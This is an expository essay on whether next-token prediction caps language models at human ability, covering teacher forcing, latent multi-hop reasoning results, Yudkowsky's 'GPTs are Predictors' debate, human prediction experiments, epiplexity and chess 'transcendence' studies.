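### A first step that training fails to teach

Teacher forcing means training a network to predict each token from the true text before it. A common criticism is that this leaves a model unprepared for its own mistakes. A model with a 1% chance of error at every token has an 87% chance of making at least one error in 200 tokens. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) point out that this argument assumes the model has learned to predict each token well, in which case a separate program might catch the errors and go back. They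 found that teacher forcing can prevent a network from learning to predict well in the first place, which is a more basic problem.

Their task uses a graph shaped like a star, with several paths leading out from a central point. The network receives a shuffled list of the links, the centre and a goal at the end of one path, and has to write out the path to the goal. Here is a small example with two paths:

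Links: 33→58, 7→12, 58→21, 12→40, 7→33, 40→85
Start: 7. Goal: 21.
Answer: 7, 33, 58, 21

The only difficult token in the answer is 33. Links lead from 7 to both 12 and 33, and to choose correctly the network has to trace the path back from the goal, 21, through 58 to 33. Under teacher forcing, the input already includes the correct 33 when the network predicts 58, so it only needs to find the link that starts at 33. The same rule gives 21. The network soon learns this rule, and the loss on the easy tokens almost disappears.

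That leaves the first step as the only source of information about how to trace a path backwards. A network that traced back almost correctly would still end up at the wrong node, so its loss would be no lower than if it had guessed. Suppose tracing back takes five steps, and the network could learn any of ten operations for each. Of the 100,000 combinations, only the one with all five operations right reduces the loss. Training works by making small improvements, and getting some of the operations right doesn't produce any.

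Bachmann and Nagarajan trained transformers and Mamba, a different type of network, on 200,000 such graphs. The networks learned to answer every training graph correctly, which they could do by memorising the first steps. On new graphs of the same shape, they did no better than picking a path at random, so with five paths they were right about 20% of the time. When given a randomly chosen first step, the networks in nearly all the settings followed that path to its end almost every time, whether or not it led to the goal.

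The objective does reward predicting the first step correctly. With five paths, a network that knew the right one would have a loss 2.3 bits lower on that token than one that guessed. The networks were also capable of solving the task. When the answers were reversed, so that the path ran from the goal to the centre, even networks trained from scratch learned it, because every step was then a simple look-up. Hiding the correct answer during training, one of several proposed changes to the objective, also worked on some of the easier graphs. So the networks failed to learn because of the shortcut, which only teacher forcing made available.

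Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect that something similar happens with fiction. An author may plan a backstory to resolve a conflict but put the conflict first. A network could learn to write the resolution from the backstory already on the page without learning to choose a conflict that the backstory will resolve. They did not test this. The rhyme experiments show that language models do learn to look ahead in some cases. This may be easier to learn from couplets than from star graphs because the previous line directly suggests a few possible rhymes, and even a rough idea of the ending improves the predictions along the way, so a network can learn the skill gradually.

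### Why written steps help, and why they are often missing

Written reasoning adds serial steps, but it can also help with questions that need very few of them. *Why think step by step?* (2023) attributes this to what tends to appear together in text. Its example is a question about the climate of France's capital. Many documents mention that Paris is the capital of France, and many describe the weather in Paris, but fewer connect the capital of France with an oceanic climate without naming the city. A model can fill the gap by going through the city:

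P(climate | country) = Σ P(capital | country) × P(climate | capital)

Training gives the model good estimates of both factors on the right side, but perhaps a poor estimate of the left side. If the model first writes "the capital of France is Paris", its next prediction uses a connection it has learned well. The paper calls this property of the data "locality" and compares it to human experience, in which people mostly encounter things that are close together in space and time. In experiments on artificial data, intermediate steps helped only when each training sample contained variables that directly influenced one another.

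*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) shows that a model can know two facts but fail to connect them. The researchers trained models, including GPT-4o, on invented facts, then asked questions that required combining two facts without written reasoning. The models failed when both facts were invented, but could succeed when one was a real fact they had learned earlier. Both kinds of question need two look-ups, so a lack of layers can't be the whole explanation for the failures. How and where a model learned a fact also affects whether it can use that fact in a longer chain of reasoning.

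Training text would teach step-by-step reasoning better if people wrote down all their steps, but they rarely do. A textbook proof that x² approaches 9 as x approaches 3 may begin by letting δ be the smaller of 1 and ε/7. The author worked out the 7 beforehand, but the calculation appears later in the proof. As in the star graphs, the model must predict the answer before it sees the reasoning that leads to it. Writers leave out other steps entirely, such as abandoned drafts, failed attempts and mental arithmetic. Yudkowsky's argument relies on this kind of text, which people spend hours writing and a network has to predict in one pass per token.

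Networks sometimes learn their own methods for steps that their training text leaves out. Anthropic studied how Claude adds 36 and 59 without writing anything down. One group of features estimated the rough size of the sum while another computed its last digit, and the model combined the two to get 95. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the 1, which matches how people write about addition. Few people describe what happens when they add in their heads, so training had to produce a method that lowered the loss without an example to copy. The method it found runs much of the computation in parallel, which suits a network with limited depth.

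### What models solve without written steps

Anthropic's researchers also traced how Claude named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Features for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". When the team replaced the Texas features with those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento". The model was therefore combining two facts within a forward pass, not just recalling a memorised answer.

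Greenblatt's *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026) measured how many reasoning steps models can chain together when they must answer immediately. One two-step question asks which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death. Tesla died at 86, so the answer is radon. A three-step question asks for the state flower of the Nth state to join the US, where N is Pushkin's age at death. Pushkin died at 37, the 37th state was Nebraska, and its flower is the goldenrod. Greenblatt chose questions with many possible answers so that a model couldn't do well by guessing a common one.

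| Model | Two steps | Three steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 10% | 4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

With four steps, every model did no better, or barely better, than guessing. The Gemini result is somewhat less certain because Google doesn't let users turn off that model's reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and counted any answer with visible reasoning as wrong, but there is a small chance that some reasoning stayed hidden.

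To get the results for Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4, Greenblatt added the numbers from 1 to 300 after each question. These numbers contain no information about the answer, but they raised Gemini's score from 46% to 60% on two-step questions and from 18% to 34% on three-step questions. Such filler tokens don't add layers, but they give the network hundreds of extra positions at which to work on the question before it has to answer. In experiments on multiplication, Wu and colleagues found signs that networks use filler this way, through pre-caching. Myopic training would not reward a network for doing useful work at a position where the next token is just the next number.

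Another comparison separates the number of facts a model must recall from the number of steps it must do in sequence. Greenblatt asked models to add two numbers they had to recall, such as an atomic number and someone's age at death. A model can recall both at the same time. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 86% of the time and Gemini 3 Pro 89%. When the question asked for the name of the element whose atomic number was the sum, the scores dropped to 7% and 36%. This version needs only one more fact, but the model can't recall it until it has the sum.

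Recalling facts from memory seems to be a large part of the difficulty. When Greenblatt put tables of all the relevant facts in the prompt, and repeated the question and the tables, Opus 4.5 correctly answered all of the two-step and three-step questions and more than 75% of the four-step ones. The number of steps a model can take in one pass therefore depends on what each step involves.

Ryan Greenblatt (2025) expressed the limit for mathematics in human time in *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*. A model's time horizon is how long a person would take to solve problems that the model gets right half the time. On fairly easy competition problems, answered immediately, Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 3.5 minutes, and the horizon of the best models had been doubling about every nine months. The 3.5-minute figure is rough because Opus 4.5 itself estimated the human times,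 which are for a typical entrant in the AIME, a US high-school contest.

If that trend has continued, the best models at the end of 2026 can in this way solve problems that take a person about nine minutes. At the same rate, they would not reach eight hours, a mathematician's working day, until early 2031. Few trends hold for that long, but the calculation gives an idea of how much current models depend on written steps for harder problems.

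## Is predicting what people write harder than writing it?

A network's limited depth affects how well it can predict, but the loss is not adjusted for this. Every bad prediction raises the loss, even one that no person could have improved on. Yudkowsky's essay *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses this fact to argue against the idea that models trained on human text are limited to human ability, and gives examples of text that is easy to write but very hard to predict.

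### Five kinds of text

Predicting a text can take more ability than writing it. Suppose a web page lists products of two prime numbers, each followed by its factors, smaller factor first. Someone writes a line by picking 89 and 97, multiplying them to get 8,633, and putting the product at the front. A network predicting that line sees 8,633 first and has to work out 89. With 300-digit primes, a computer can do the multiplication in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to recover the primes from the product. A predictor that can't factor the product incurs a loss of nearly 1,000 bits on the first prime, even though the product determines it. The example only concerns the difficulty of the task, and Yudkowsky grants that GPT models won't learn to factor large numbers.

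Text that contains hashes can also be harder to predict than to write. A hash function turns any text into a string of apparently random characters, and a good one is practically impossible to reverse. Anyone can write a list that gives each hash before its original text, but predicting the text requires reversing the hash. Yudkowsky concludes that GPT models have a harder task than generative adversarial networks, in which a generator network makes up examples and a second network tries to tell them from real ones. The generator could invent a text, hash it and print the hash first. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, objected in the comments that a generator which has to complete a given text convincingly has an even harder task than a next-token predictor. The generator's task is easy in Yudkowsky's example because it can choose its own hash.

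Predicting text can be harder than writing it when the text reports events. Researchers who can't foresee the outcome of an experiment can run it and write down what happened, but a predictor of their results section has to give that outcome a high probability in advance. The same is true of the events in a news story. The writer doesn't even need to understand what happened. *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2026) gives the example, credited to Yudkowsky and Soares, of doctors writing notes on patients with a new disease. The notes record that a bat farmer came in with a cough and later developed a fever. The doctors can write this without any theory of the disease, but a good theory would help to predict the notes. According to the essay, a network trained to predict such notes eventually builds a theory. The example doesn't establish that, because learning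 how often a fever follows a cough would also lower the loss.

Machines also produce some of the text online. *Is GPT-N bounded by human capabilities?* gives the example of chess games between copies of Stockfish, a program that plays far better than any person. A human may have typed out the moves, but a network would need Stockfish's level of chess skill to predict them as well as possible. The essay adds that a given network may be unable to learn this.

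Yudkowsky's next case is human error. Suppose a pupil adding 47 and 38 forgets to carry the 1 three times in ten. The best prediction gives 85 a probability of 70% and 75 a probability of 30%. The predictor needs both the right and wrong methods and an estimate of how often the pupil slips, while the pupil makes the mistake effortlessly. Yudkowsky compares the predictor to an actress who knows someone well enough to make that person's mistakes on stage, which doesn't mean that she is equally error-prone.

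The most extreme case is made-up words. Someone inventing words might say "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa mongo", though any other sounds would have done as well. Yudkowsky imagines a mind that hears the first three words, perhaps after reading everything the speaker has ever posted, and gives "mongo" a 20% probability. He doesn't suggest that GPT models can do this. The mind's loss on "mongo" would be 2.3 bits, compared with 15 bits for a predictor that knew only which letters tend to follow each other and lost 3 bits per letter.

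### From reward to result

The cases show that the objective keeps rewarding improvement beyond the human level. A network that predicted experimental results slightly better than the best scientists would have a lower loss than one that only matched them. This refutes the argument that a network has nothing to gain from abilities that the people who wrote its training text lacked.

The best possible predictor of human text would be far more capable than any person, because it could factor huge numbers and crack hashes, but it would need computing power that nobody has.

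Even if predicting text is harder than writing it, training may not produce a superhuman predictor. A commenter defending Yudkowsky's essay said it was about the gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the weights, and that this still points towards greater ability when a model reaches human level. That is doubtful for tasks like factoring large numbers or reversing hashes, because a half-finished method of factoring predicts no better than a guess. The same problem kept networks from learning the first step in Bachmann and Nagarajan's star graphs. Yudkowsky's most ordinary example, the results sections of scientific papers, is the best guide to real training because partial knowledge improves predictions. A network that learns how one class of drugs affects blood pressure can predict many trials a little better, and each further piece of pharmacology helps a little more.

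### Replies to Yudkowsky

The day after *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* came out, Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, posted a long reply, which also appears under the EA Forum's copy of the essay. Kulveit agreed that predicting internet text doesn't limit a network to human intelligence, but disputed Yudkowsky's statement that the training task is, as a "naked mathematical truth", harder than being a human.

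Kulveit argued that human brains make predictions too, and that part of what they do is reduce their errors in predicting what the senses will report. Scott Alexander draws the same parallel in Astral Codex Ten, based on predictive coding, a theory in neuroscience. Predicting sensory input perfectly would also require understanding everything in the universe that anyone can understand. Kulveit's example is a friend who worked on the data behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, work that required a model of what vast numbers of particle collisions would look like after passing through a complicated set of detectors and computers. If predicting text and predicting sensory input are both unlimited tasks, we can't use their difficulty to judge which system will be more capable. Kulveit thinks it is more useful to ask what data each system gets, how it is built and how it divides its limited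 resources between predictions.

A network with limited capacity would gain very little from learning how a particular person invents nonsense words. Kulveit distinguishes systematic errors from random ones. If a pupil always forgets to carry, the simplest way to predict the answer is to use the same faulty method, which takes no more skill than the pupil has. If the errors are random, predicting exactly when one will happen is practically impossible.

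Christiano made a related point with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a player sees the opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play requires breaking the encryption, which is in some sense much harder than proving Fermat's last theorem. But a program that wins a third of its games does no better than random play, and the difficulty of perfect play is no reason to call it brilliant. Christiano added that reaching GPT-4's loss on its own task is probably much easier than matching human performance on the tasks humans face.

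Other commenters complained that the title claims more than the essay shows. The essay argues that the training task is prediction, but concludes that GPT models themselves are predictors, not imitators or simulators. They had the same complaint about "harder than being an actual human", because the examples show only that human ability isn't enough to do the task perfectly. Yudkowsky confirmed that he meant this weaker claim. People are imperfect at plenty of tasks, such as chess or calculating the digits of pi, and there is no reason for a system trained on one of them to stop at the human level. On this reading, the essay is right that human ability isn't a ceiling, but it gives little reason to expect networks to think differently from people.

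Christiano also asked whether a model does its most useful thinking in order to predict what people would say, or does that thinking by predicting what they would say. The loss function doesn't settle this. One test is to have a model forecast the outcome of a news story directly, and then have it predict a person reasoning about the outcome step by step. If the second forecast is better, a significant part of the model's ability comes from copying the steps that people take. Christiano expected each method to do better in some respects, since a model picks up a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories that people lack, but expected copying human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable work.

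### How well do people predict text?

People are bad at next-token prediction. In *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (2022), Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues had 60 people read web text and guess each token before seeing it. The participants were staff and advisers of the researchers' lab or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, a model from 2020, got 56% right on the same dataset. GPT-Neo-125M, which is more than a thousand times smaller than GPT-3, beat every participant. Even the seven people who made over 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, scored only 26% to 32%.

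Shlegeris and colleagues mention a similar result by Goldstein and colleagues. On a podcast transcript, the combined guesses of 50 people were right 28% of the time, compared with 36% for GPT-2.

Part of the gap comes from how the tokenizer splits words. The players had not studied this, so someone who expected the right word could still choose the wrong piece of it. When the researchers repeated the comparison using only whole-word tokens, which made up 62% of the total, the gap shrank considerably. They couldn't tell how much of the reduction was due to the splitting, because their filter also removed many rare names, and models may have learned far more of those than people have.

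A top guess is also a poor substitute for the loss, which depends on the probability of the true token. Nobody can write down probabilities for 50,000 tokens, so the second game asked people to compare two at a time. Its 54 players read the start of a text and two candidates for the next token, one real and one generated by GPT-2 small. They then chose one of 11 probabilities, from 1% to 99%, that a given candidate was the real one. The researchers could work backwards from such answers, because for any predictor h

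h(true token) = 1 / Σ [h(token) / h(true token)]

where the sum runs over every possible token. If the true token has a probability of 1/2 and two others have 1/4 each, the ratios are 1, 1/2 and 1/2. They add up to 2, which gives back the probability of 1/2. Asking for 50,000 ratios per text was out of the question, so the team estimated the sum from about ten, weighted to correct for how GPT-2 small had chosen the candidates.

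By this measure people did worse than GPT-2 small, but the estimate is rough. It assumes that all the players would give the same probabilities. With so few comparisons, it overstates how well any predictor does, by up to about 0.5 bits in tests on models. It also understates how well people do if they have sensible expectations but express them poorly as percentages, and some players found the scoring hard to follow. The evidence that people predict worse than much larger models is stronger than the evidence for any ranking against GPT-2 small.

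Another problem with the comparison is that the people tested had little practice at predicting text. Testing people who had played chess for only five hours would be a poor way to measure human ability at the game. The brain may also anticipate words in ways that people can't turn into deliberate guesses.

Reading times partly avoid this last problem, because people slow down at unexpected words without having to predict anything. Researchers compare the time people spend on each word with its surprisal, which is a model's loss on that word. *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit to Human Reading Times?* (Oh and Schuler, 2023) compared models of different sizes from the GPT-Neo and OPT families. The larger models had a lower loss but matched human reading times less well. For example, they underestimated how long readers spend on names. Oh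 and Schuler suspect that larger models memorise more sequences from their training text, which lowers the surprisal of names that still slow readers down. Reading times depend on more than expectation, so they can't rank people against models. But these results suggest that beyond a certain point, a lower loss makes a model less like a human reader.

GPT-2 may have beaten people at next-token prediction, but it wrote far worse than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one reasonable continuation, while a predictor has to spread its probabilities over all the plausible ones, which sometimes takes very broad knowledge. This supports Yudkowsky's view that predicting text and writing it are different tasks. It also makes beating people at next-token prediction a weak sign of other abilities, since models did so years before they could write a decent essay.

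### What a small drop in loss can mean

The loss gives every token equal weight, even though people care about some tokens more than others. One comment on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* uses the example "It was a rainy day in Nairobi, the capital of". Someone testing a model's knowledge is interested in whether it predicts "Kenya" next, but the loss gives the same weight to predicting "capital" after "the".

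Researchers often measure loss in nats, which use natural logarithms (1 nat is about 1.44 bits). Suppose one model's average loss is 0.01 nats per token lower than another's. The average doesn't show whether the model is slightly better on every token, or 5 nats better on one token in 500 and no better on the rest. An improvement of 5 nats can raise the probability of the right token from 0.5% to 74%, so in the second case the better model may have a skill that the other lacks completely.

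Some skills, like naming the culprit in a detective novel, help predict so few tokens that they barely change the average loss. But even if only one token in a million depends on a skill, a training set of 9 trillion tokens contains 9 million such tokens to learn from.

Small differences add up over a long text, as they do when a reader tells two authors apart. With a gap of 0.01 nats per token, an ideal judge has 10 nats of evidence after 1,000 tokens, or odds of about 22,000 to 1.

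Barnett and Besiroglu (2023), of the research institute Epoch AI, built a forecasting method called the direct approach on this arithmetic. It starts from a scaling law, a formula for how the loss falls towards the irreducible entropy as developers use larger models and more data. The gap between the loss and that entropy determines how quickly an ideal judge could tell the model from human writers. Barnett and Besiroglu argue that if the judge would need more text than a scientific paper contains, the model is good enough to do the work of writing such papers. The scaling law then gives the computing power needed to train such a model. They treat this as a rough upper limit, since a model might do the work well long before its writing became indistinguishable from a person's.

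The forecast depends heavily on the irreducible entropy, which nobody knows exactly. DeepMind estimated it at 1.69 nats per token in its 2022 Chinchilla scaling law. Besiroglu and others refitted the data in 2024 and got 1.82. A model with a loss of 1.83 is 0.14 nats above the first estimate and 0.01 above the second. To gather 10 nats of evidence, the ideal judge would need about 70 tokens in the first case and 1,000 in the second.

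The gap also measures the evidence in text that people wrote, but the judge in the forecast reads text that the model wrote. Suppose that at each step a model gives a total probability of 0.1% to tokens that no person would write there. This adds only 0.001 nats per token to its loss. But in 1,000 tokens of its own writing, the model has a 63% chance of producing at least one such token, which would immediately reveal that a model wrote the text.

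Even a model that passed the test perfectly might not be able to replace a scientist. When a paper's methods section leaves the outcome of the experiment open, a perfect predictor would sample one of the plausible outcomes, often a false one. A judge who knew only what papers are like would have no reason to reject it, but someone would still have to run an experiment to find out which outcome is true.

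### Can a predictor learn more than the source contains?

Kulveit argued that a predictor's limits matter more than the difficulty of its task. A limit on computing power can even give a predictor more to learn, according to Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*. They consider all the programs that can predict a dataset within a given time, and pick the one that minimises

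length of the program + expected loss on the data

with both terms in bits. The length of this program is the dataset's epiplexity, which measures how much structure a predictor with that much time can usefully learn. The loss that remains is the part that looks random to it. A long record of coin tosses has almost no epiplexity, because a very short program predicts it as well as any other. The same is true of a page that repeats 01 over and over, though there the remaining loss is also tiny.

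The sum gives a rough test of when a rare skill is worth having. A skill that saves 2 bits on each of 9 million tokens saves 18 million bits, so the best program includes it if describing it takes fewer bits than that. Ordinary training doesn't minimise this sum directly, but a similar trade-off applies to a network with limited capacity.

Finzi and colleagues illustrate their main claim with Conway's Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is either alive or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. This rule can be programmed in a few lines. A predictor with enough time has to learn only the rule, because it can apply it 1,000 times to find the state of the grid 1,000 steps later.

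A predictor without that much time needs shortcuts. Some patterns in the game stay still, others repeat, and small ones called gliders travel diagonally across the grid. A predictor that recognises these patterns, and has learned how fast they move and what happens when they collide, can forecast a good deal without working through every step. None of this knowledge is stated in the rule, and it takes far more space to write down than the rule does.

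The researchers have not proved that the Game of Life meets their formal definition of this effect, but they found evidence for it in rule 54, a simpler system with a single row of cells. They trained one transformer to predict a later state directly and another to write out the states in between. With more computing power, the first transformer predicted better and its estimated epiplexity rose. Beyond a certain amount of computing power, the second suddenly became the better predictor and the estimate dropped sharply, probably because the second transformer had learned to apply the short rule repeatedly.

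A hard prediction task doesn't necessarily contain structure that a network can learn. The team also trained networks to predict the state of a row of 64 cells after 48 steps under three different rules. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating behaviour, the loss fell quickly and levelled off. Under rule 30 the networks made no progress at all, and under rule 54 they kept improving slowly with more computing power. Yudkowsky's hashes resemble rule 30, since a realistic network can learn nothing from them even though the objective rewards predicting them. The notes on the new disease are probably closer to rule 54.

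Another experiment directly tested the difference between generating and predicting. A program filled 32 cells at random, applied rule 30 four times, and hid some of the starting cells. The network received the remaining starting cells and had to predict the result. To predict well, it had to work out the hidden cells, which the program never has to do. The networks reached the lowest possible loss, but the computing power they needed grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as one would expect if they were checking every combination.

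An easier version used sequences of eight symbols, generated from a table of how often each symbol follows each of the others. When the researchers hid part of the table, the network learned to use the visible part and to estimate the rest from the sequence so far. Its final loss matched the theoretical value for a predictor that does both. The program that generated the sequences has no method for estimating anything, so here the network clearly learned a skill that the program didn't have.

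Harder prediction can also leave a network with more useful knowledge. Finzi's team trained some networks on chess games with the moves first and the final position last, and others on the same games with the final position first. Predicting the moves from the final position is harder, and the networks that did this ended up with higher loss but also higher epiplexity. After further training, they were about as good as the others at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was ahead.

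These results apply only partly to human writing. A network can easily contain more structure than the rule of the Game of Life, but it is unlikely to contain more than the billions of people who produce text and the world they describe. The comparison works better for single passages. A novelist can choose the murderer first and then plant the clues, whereas a predictor has to infer the murderer from the clues. The predictor may therefore learn a kind of inference that the novelist never used to write the book.

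Finzi and colleagues also estimated the epiplexity of real data, using networks with up to 160 million weights. Web text had more epiplexity than chess games or small images with the same number of tokens, though in all three it was a tiny fraction of the total information. The estimates measure how much structure networks of that size extracted from the text, but not what kind. Knowledge of how diseases progress and of how forum users sign their posts both add to the figure.

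## Can a predictor outperform the people whose text it learned from?

The human ceiling is a claim about tasks such as writing, answering questions or playing chess, so models' success at predicting text doesn't refute it. A model could outperform its sources at such tasks by leaving out their individual mistakes, by combining knowledge that no single person has, or by extending a pattern of skill past the best person in the data. Experiments provide good evidence for the first two, but very little for the third.

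### Leaving out individual mistakes

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained three small transformers on chess games from the website Lichess, one on games by players rated up to 1000, one up to 1300 and one up to 1500. Each network had 50 million weights and learned to predict the written record of a game, character by character. The networks received no rules, no picture of the board and no ratings. To rate them, the researchers had each one play 300 games against the chess program Stockfish at three strengths. A network lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

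At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 played at about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither outperformed the best players in its training data. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not outperform its best players even at low temperature.

Suppose 60% of players find the best move in a certain position, and the other 40% divide evenly among four different mistakes. A network that has learned these frequencies exactly will play the best move 60% of the time at a temperature of T = 1 and 90% of the time at T = 1/2, and this share approaches 100% as T approaches 0. But if 70% of players make the same mistake and 30% find the best move, the network will play the best move only 30% of the time at T = 1, and this share approaches 0% as T approaches 0. Lowering the temperature works like a vote among the players, so it removes mistakes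 that vary from player to player but makes a mistake that most players share more frequent.

Zhang and colleagues proved that a low temperature is necessary in a simplified setting, where each player is equally likely to have made any given move and the network fits the data perfectly. At T = 1, the network's score is then the average of the players' scores:

network's score = (score of player 1 + … + score of player k) / k

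An average can't be higher than its largest term, so the network can't beat the best player at a temperature of 1. The researchers also proved that it will beat the best player at every sufficiently low temperature if and only if it would do so by always choosing the most likely move.

A predictor that chooses the most common move can outperform the chess players it learned from in at least two cases. In the first, a single player sometimes moves at random and otherwise plays perfectly. Even if this player moves at random 90% of the time, in a position with 20 legal moves the best move has a probability of 14.5% and each of the others 4.5%, so the predictor always chooses the best move. In the second, each player is perfect in one type of position and random elsewhere, and the test includes at least two of these types. Real players' mistakes are not random, so we can't use the theorem behind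 these cases to predict whether a real chess network will outperform its players.

The chess results fit the explanation. In 100 games played by the network trained on the weakest players, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.001 increased the share of moves that matched Stockfish's first choice from 23% to 30%. It raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points on average, but by more than five in some positions. Weak players often play reasonably until they make a serious blunder, which is when a vote helps most.

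Zhang's team suggests that the third network failed because a 1500-rated player isn't just a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes, whereas a 1000-rated player is roughly a 1500-rated player who does. In positions that came up often, the moves of players rated up to 1500 were indeed less varied than those of weaker players. This evidence is indirect, because stronger players may also agree more often on good moves, and it leaves out most positions in the middle of a game, which were too rare to include. The network's own limits could be another reason, since the two successful networks also stopped at about 1500, which may be close to the best that a network of this size can do without a board.

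Zhang's team also found that lower temperatures improved language models' answers to questions about Wikipedia passages. But lower temperatures favor the most likely tokens, which in ordinary language don't always lead to the most common answer. If 60% of writers give the right answer, split evenly among three wordings, and 40% give the same wrong answer in one wording, the wrong answer is the most likely text. Sampling many answers and grouping those with the same meaning before counting them avoids this problem.

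These networks played better than anyone in their data, which refutes the strict version of the human ceiling, at least for chess. But they did so by making fewer mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues point out that this is not evidence that a model can produce "novel solutions that a human expert would be incapable of devising".

### Combining what different writers know

A chess player can at least attempt any position, but most people know nothing about most subjects. In *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied how a model can benefit when its sources know different things. They built a large collection of facts about fictional people, places and other things, so that no model could have learned them earlier. They then trained a language model on paragraphs written by simulated experts, each of whom knew some of the facts and had false beliefs about others.

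The first experiment repeated the test of individual mistakes. Each expert knew a random 20% of the facts and was wrong about the rest. After training on text from 100 such experts, GPT-2 answered over 80% of questions correctly at temperature 0, but about as many as a single expert at temperature 1. At temperature 0 the model gives its most probable answer, which acts like a vote among the experts. The vote worked even though most statements were false, because the experts' wrong answers differed from each other.

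Outside such experiments, people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so a vote may fail. A model can still do well if the people who know a subject write most of the text about it. Suppose a lawyer and a cryptographer each correctly answer 90% of the questions in their own field and 30% of those in the other's. On a test split evenly between the two fields, each scores 60%. If both write equally often about each field, a model that samples at T = 1 also scores 60%. But if the specialist writes 90% of the text in each field, the model scores 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 30%, or 84%. It beats both writers without a lower temperature because it mostly imitates the specialist in each field.

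For two writers, a and b, Abreu and colleagues proved that a model can do this only if

average of [(a's score − b's score) × (P(a wrote it) − P(b wrote it))] > 0

where the average is over all the test questions. In the example, the specialist's score is higher by 0.6 and the specialist's share of the text by 0.8, so the average is 0.48. A positive average is necessary, but it doesn't guarantee success.

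In the experiment, the researchers divided the facts into 5,000 areas of expertise. Each expert knew only 1% of the facts in one version and 10% in another. With enough experts, the model was almost perfectly accurate in both versions. Accuracy was higher when the experts kept more closely to subjects they knew. This suggests that a model should do better on cryptography, for example, which few amateurs write about, than on diet, which attracts many amateur writers.

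The researchers' last test used questions that no single expert could answer. One expert might know which company a person works for and another who founded the company, but neither can name the founder of that person's employer. This time the model was Llama 3.2 1B. Its training data included 80,000 combinations of two facts like these, but in each one a single expert knew both. On new combinations that required two experts, it was right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for a simple method based on which names and relations tend to occur together.

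The model had learned almost all the individual facts, so its main difficulty was combining them. Stating the individual facts in more varied wording raised its accuracy only to 37%. When it wrote out the intermediate fact first, its accuracy rose to over 60%. Writing out the steps splits the problem into two questions, each of which some expert could answer. Newer models can combine more facts without written steps, as Greenblatt's results showed.

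A model can give correct answers that nobody who wrote its training data knew, as long as those answers follow from facts that different people knew. In science, the relevant facts may be scattered over thousands of papers, more than anyone has time to read. But Abreu and colleagues note that their framework leaves out "skill discovery", where the model would need an ability that none of its sources had.

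### Asking what a wiser person would do

In 2023, Patel asked Ilya Sutskever whether next-token prediction can only match human performance. Sutskever replied that if the network is capable enough, you can ask it what a person with "great insight, wisdom, and capability" would do. Such a person may not exist, but the network might be able to extrapolate from ordinary people. If it has learned how people's thoughts and characteristics affect what they do, it could estimate how someone with a combination of characteristics that nobody has would act. He thought this would work to a considerable degree, though "not indefinitely".

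The main difficulty is that the loss measures predictions only on text that exists. That text includes speeches by extraordinarily wise characters, but novelists of ordinary wisdom wrote those speeches. A network that predicts them more accurately has learned more about how novelists imagine wisdom, so its answers may sound wise without being right. To answer as Sutskever hoped, the network would have to generalise in a way that its training never tested.

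Some of what he described doesn't need extrapolation, however. A person who never made careless mistakes and knew both law and cryptography would outperform most people, and a model can approach that performance by leaving out mistakes and combining knowledge. In experiments Andreas described, naming a careful professor in the prompt made a model's answers more truthful. That result supports the idea of asking for a better writer, but the training data includes plenty of writing by careful professors, so the result doesn't show that a model can extrapolate beyond the writers it learned from.

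Chess would allow a clearer test. Researchers could train a network on games labelled with the players' ratings, all 1500 or below, and then ask it for a game between players rated 2000. If the network had learned how stronger players differ from weaker ones, beyond blundering less, it might play in ways that no one in its data did. Zhang's networks had no ratings to learn from, so their success doesn't show whether a network could do this.

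Sutskever's 2023 argument assumed a network that generalises well, and his later comments make it less convincing for the models of the time. In another interview with Patel in November 2025, summarised in *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that current models generalise dramatically worse than people. His example was a model that alternates between introducing and fixing bugs in a program and seems unable to learn from its own correction. This criticism applies to particular models, though, and doesn't show that prediction could never produce a network that generalises well.

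In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026) makes a more general objection. Zahavy accepts that AI has mastered finding patterns in data and is rapidly mastering formal proof, but argues that it lacks a way to come up with new explanations. The paper uses Einstein's general theory of relativity to challenge some researchers' view that creativity is data compression. Einstein had very few observations that called for a new theory, so there was little to compress. This argument concerns one kind of discovery and doesn't rule out predicting new results in fields that already have a large literature.

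### Predicting the results of experiments

*Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results* (Luo, Rechardt and colleagues, 2024) tested whether models can predict results that weren't in their training data. Its benchmark, BrainBench, uses summaries of studies published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023. For each of 200 studies, a neuroscientist wrote a second version of the summary with the same background and methods but a different result that still made sense. The task was to pick the real summary, so guessing would give 50%. The researchers counted the version with the lower perplexity as the model's choice.

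The 15 models averaged 81.4%, compared with 63.4% for the 171 neuroscientists, and every model beat the human average. Even the 20% of participants who rated themselves most expert on a given study were right only 66.2% of the time. Models with 7 billion weights did about as well as larger ones. Base models did better than versions of the same models trained for conversation, so next-token prediction alone was enough to produce the ability.

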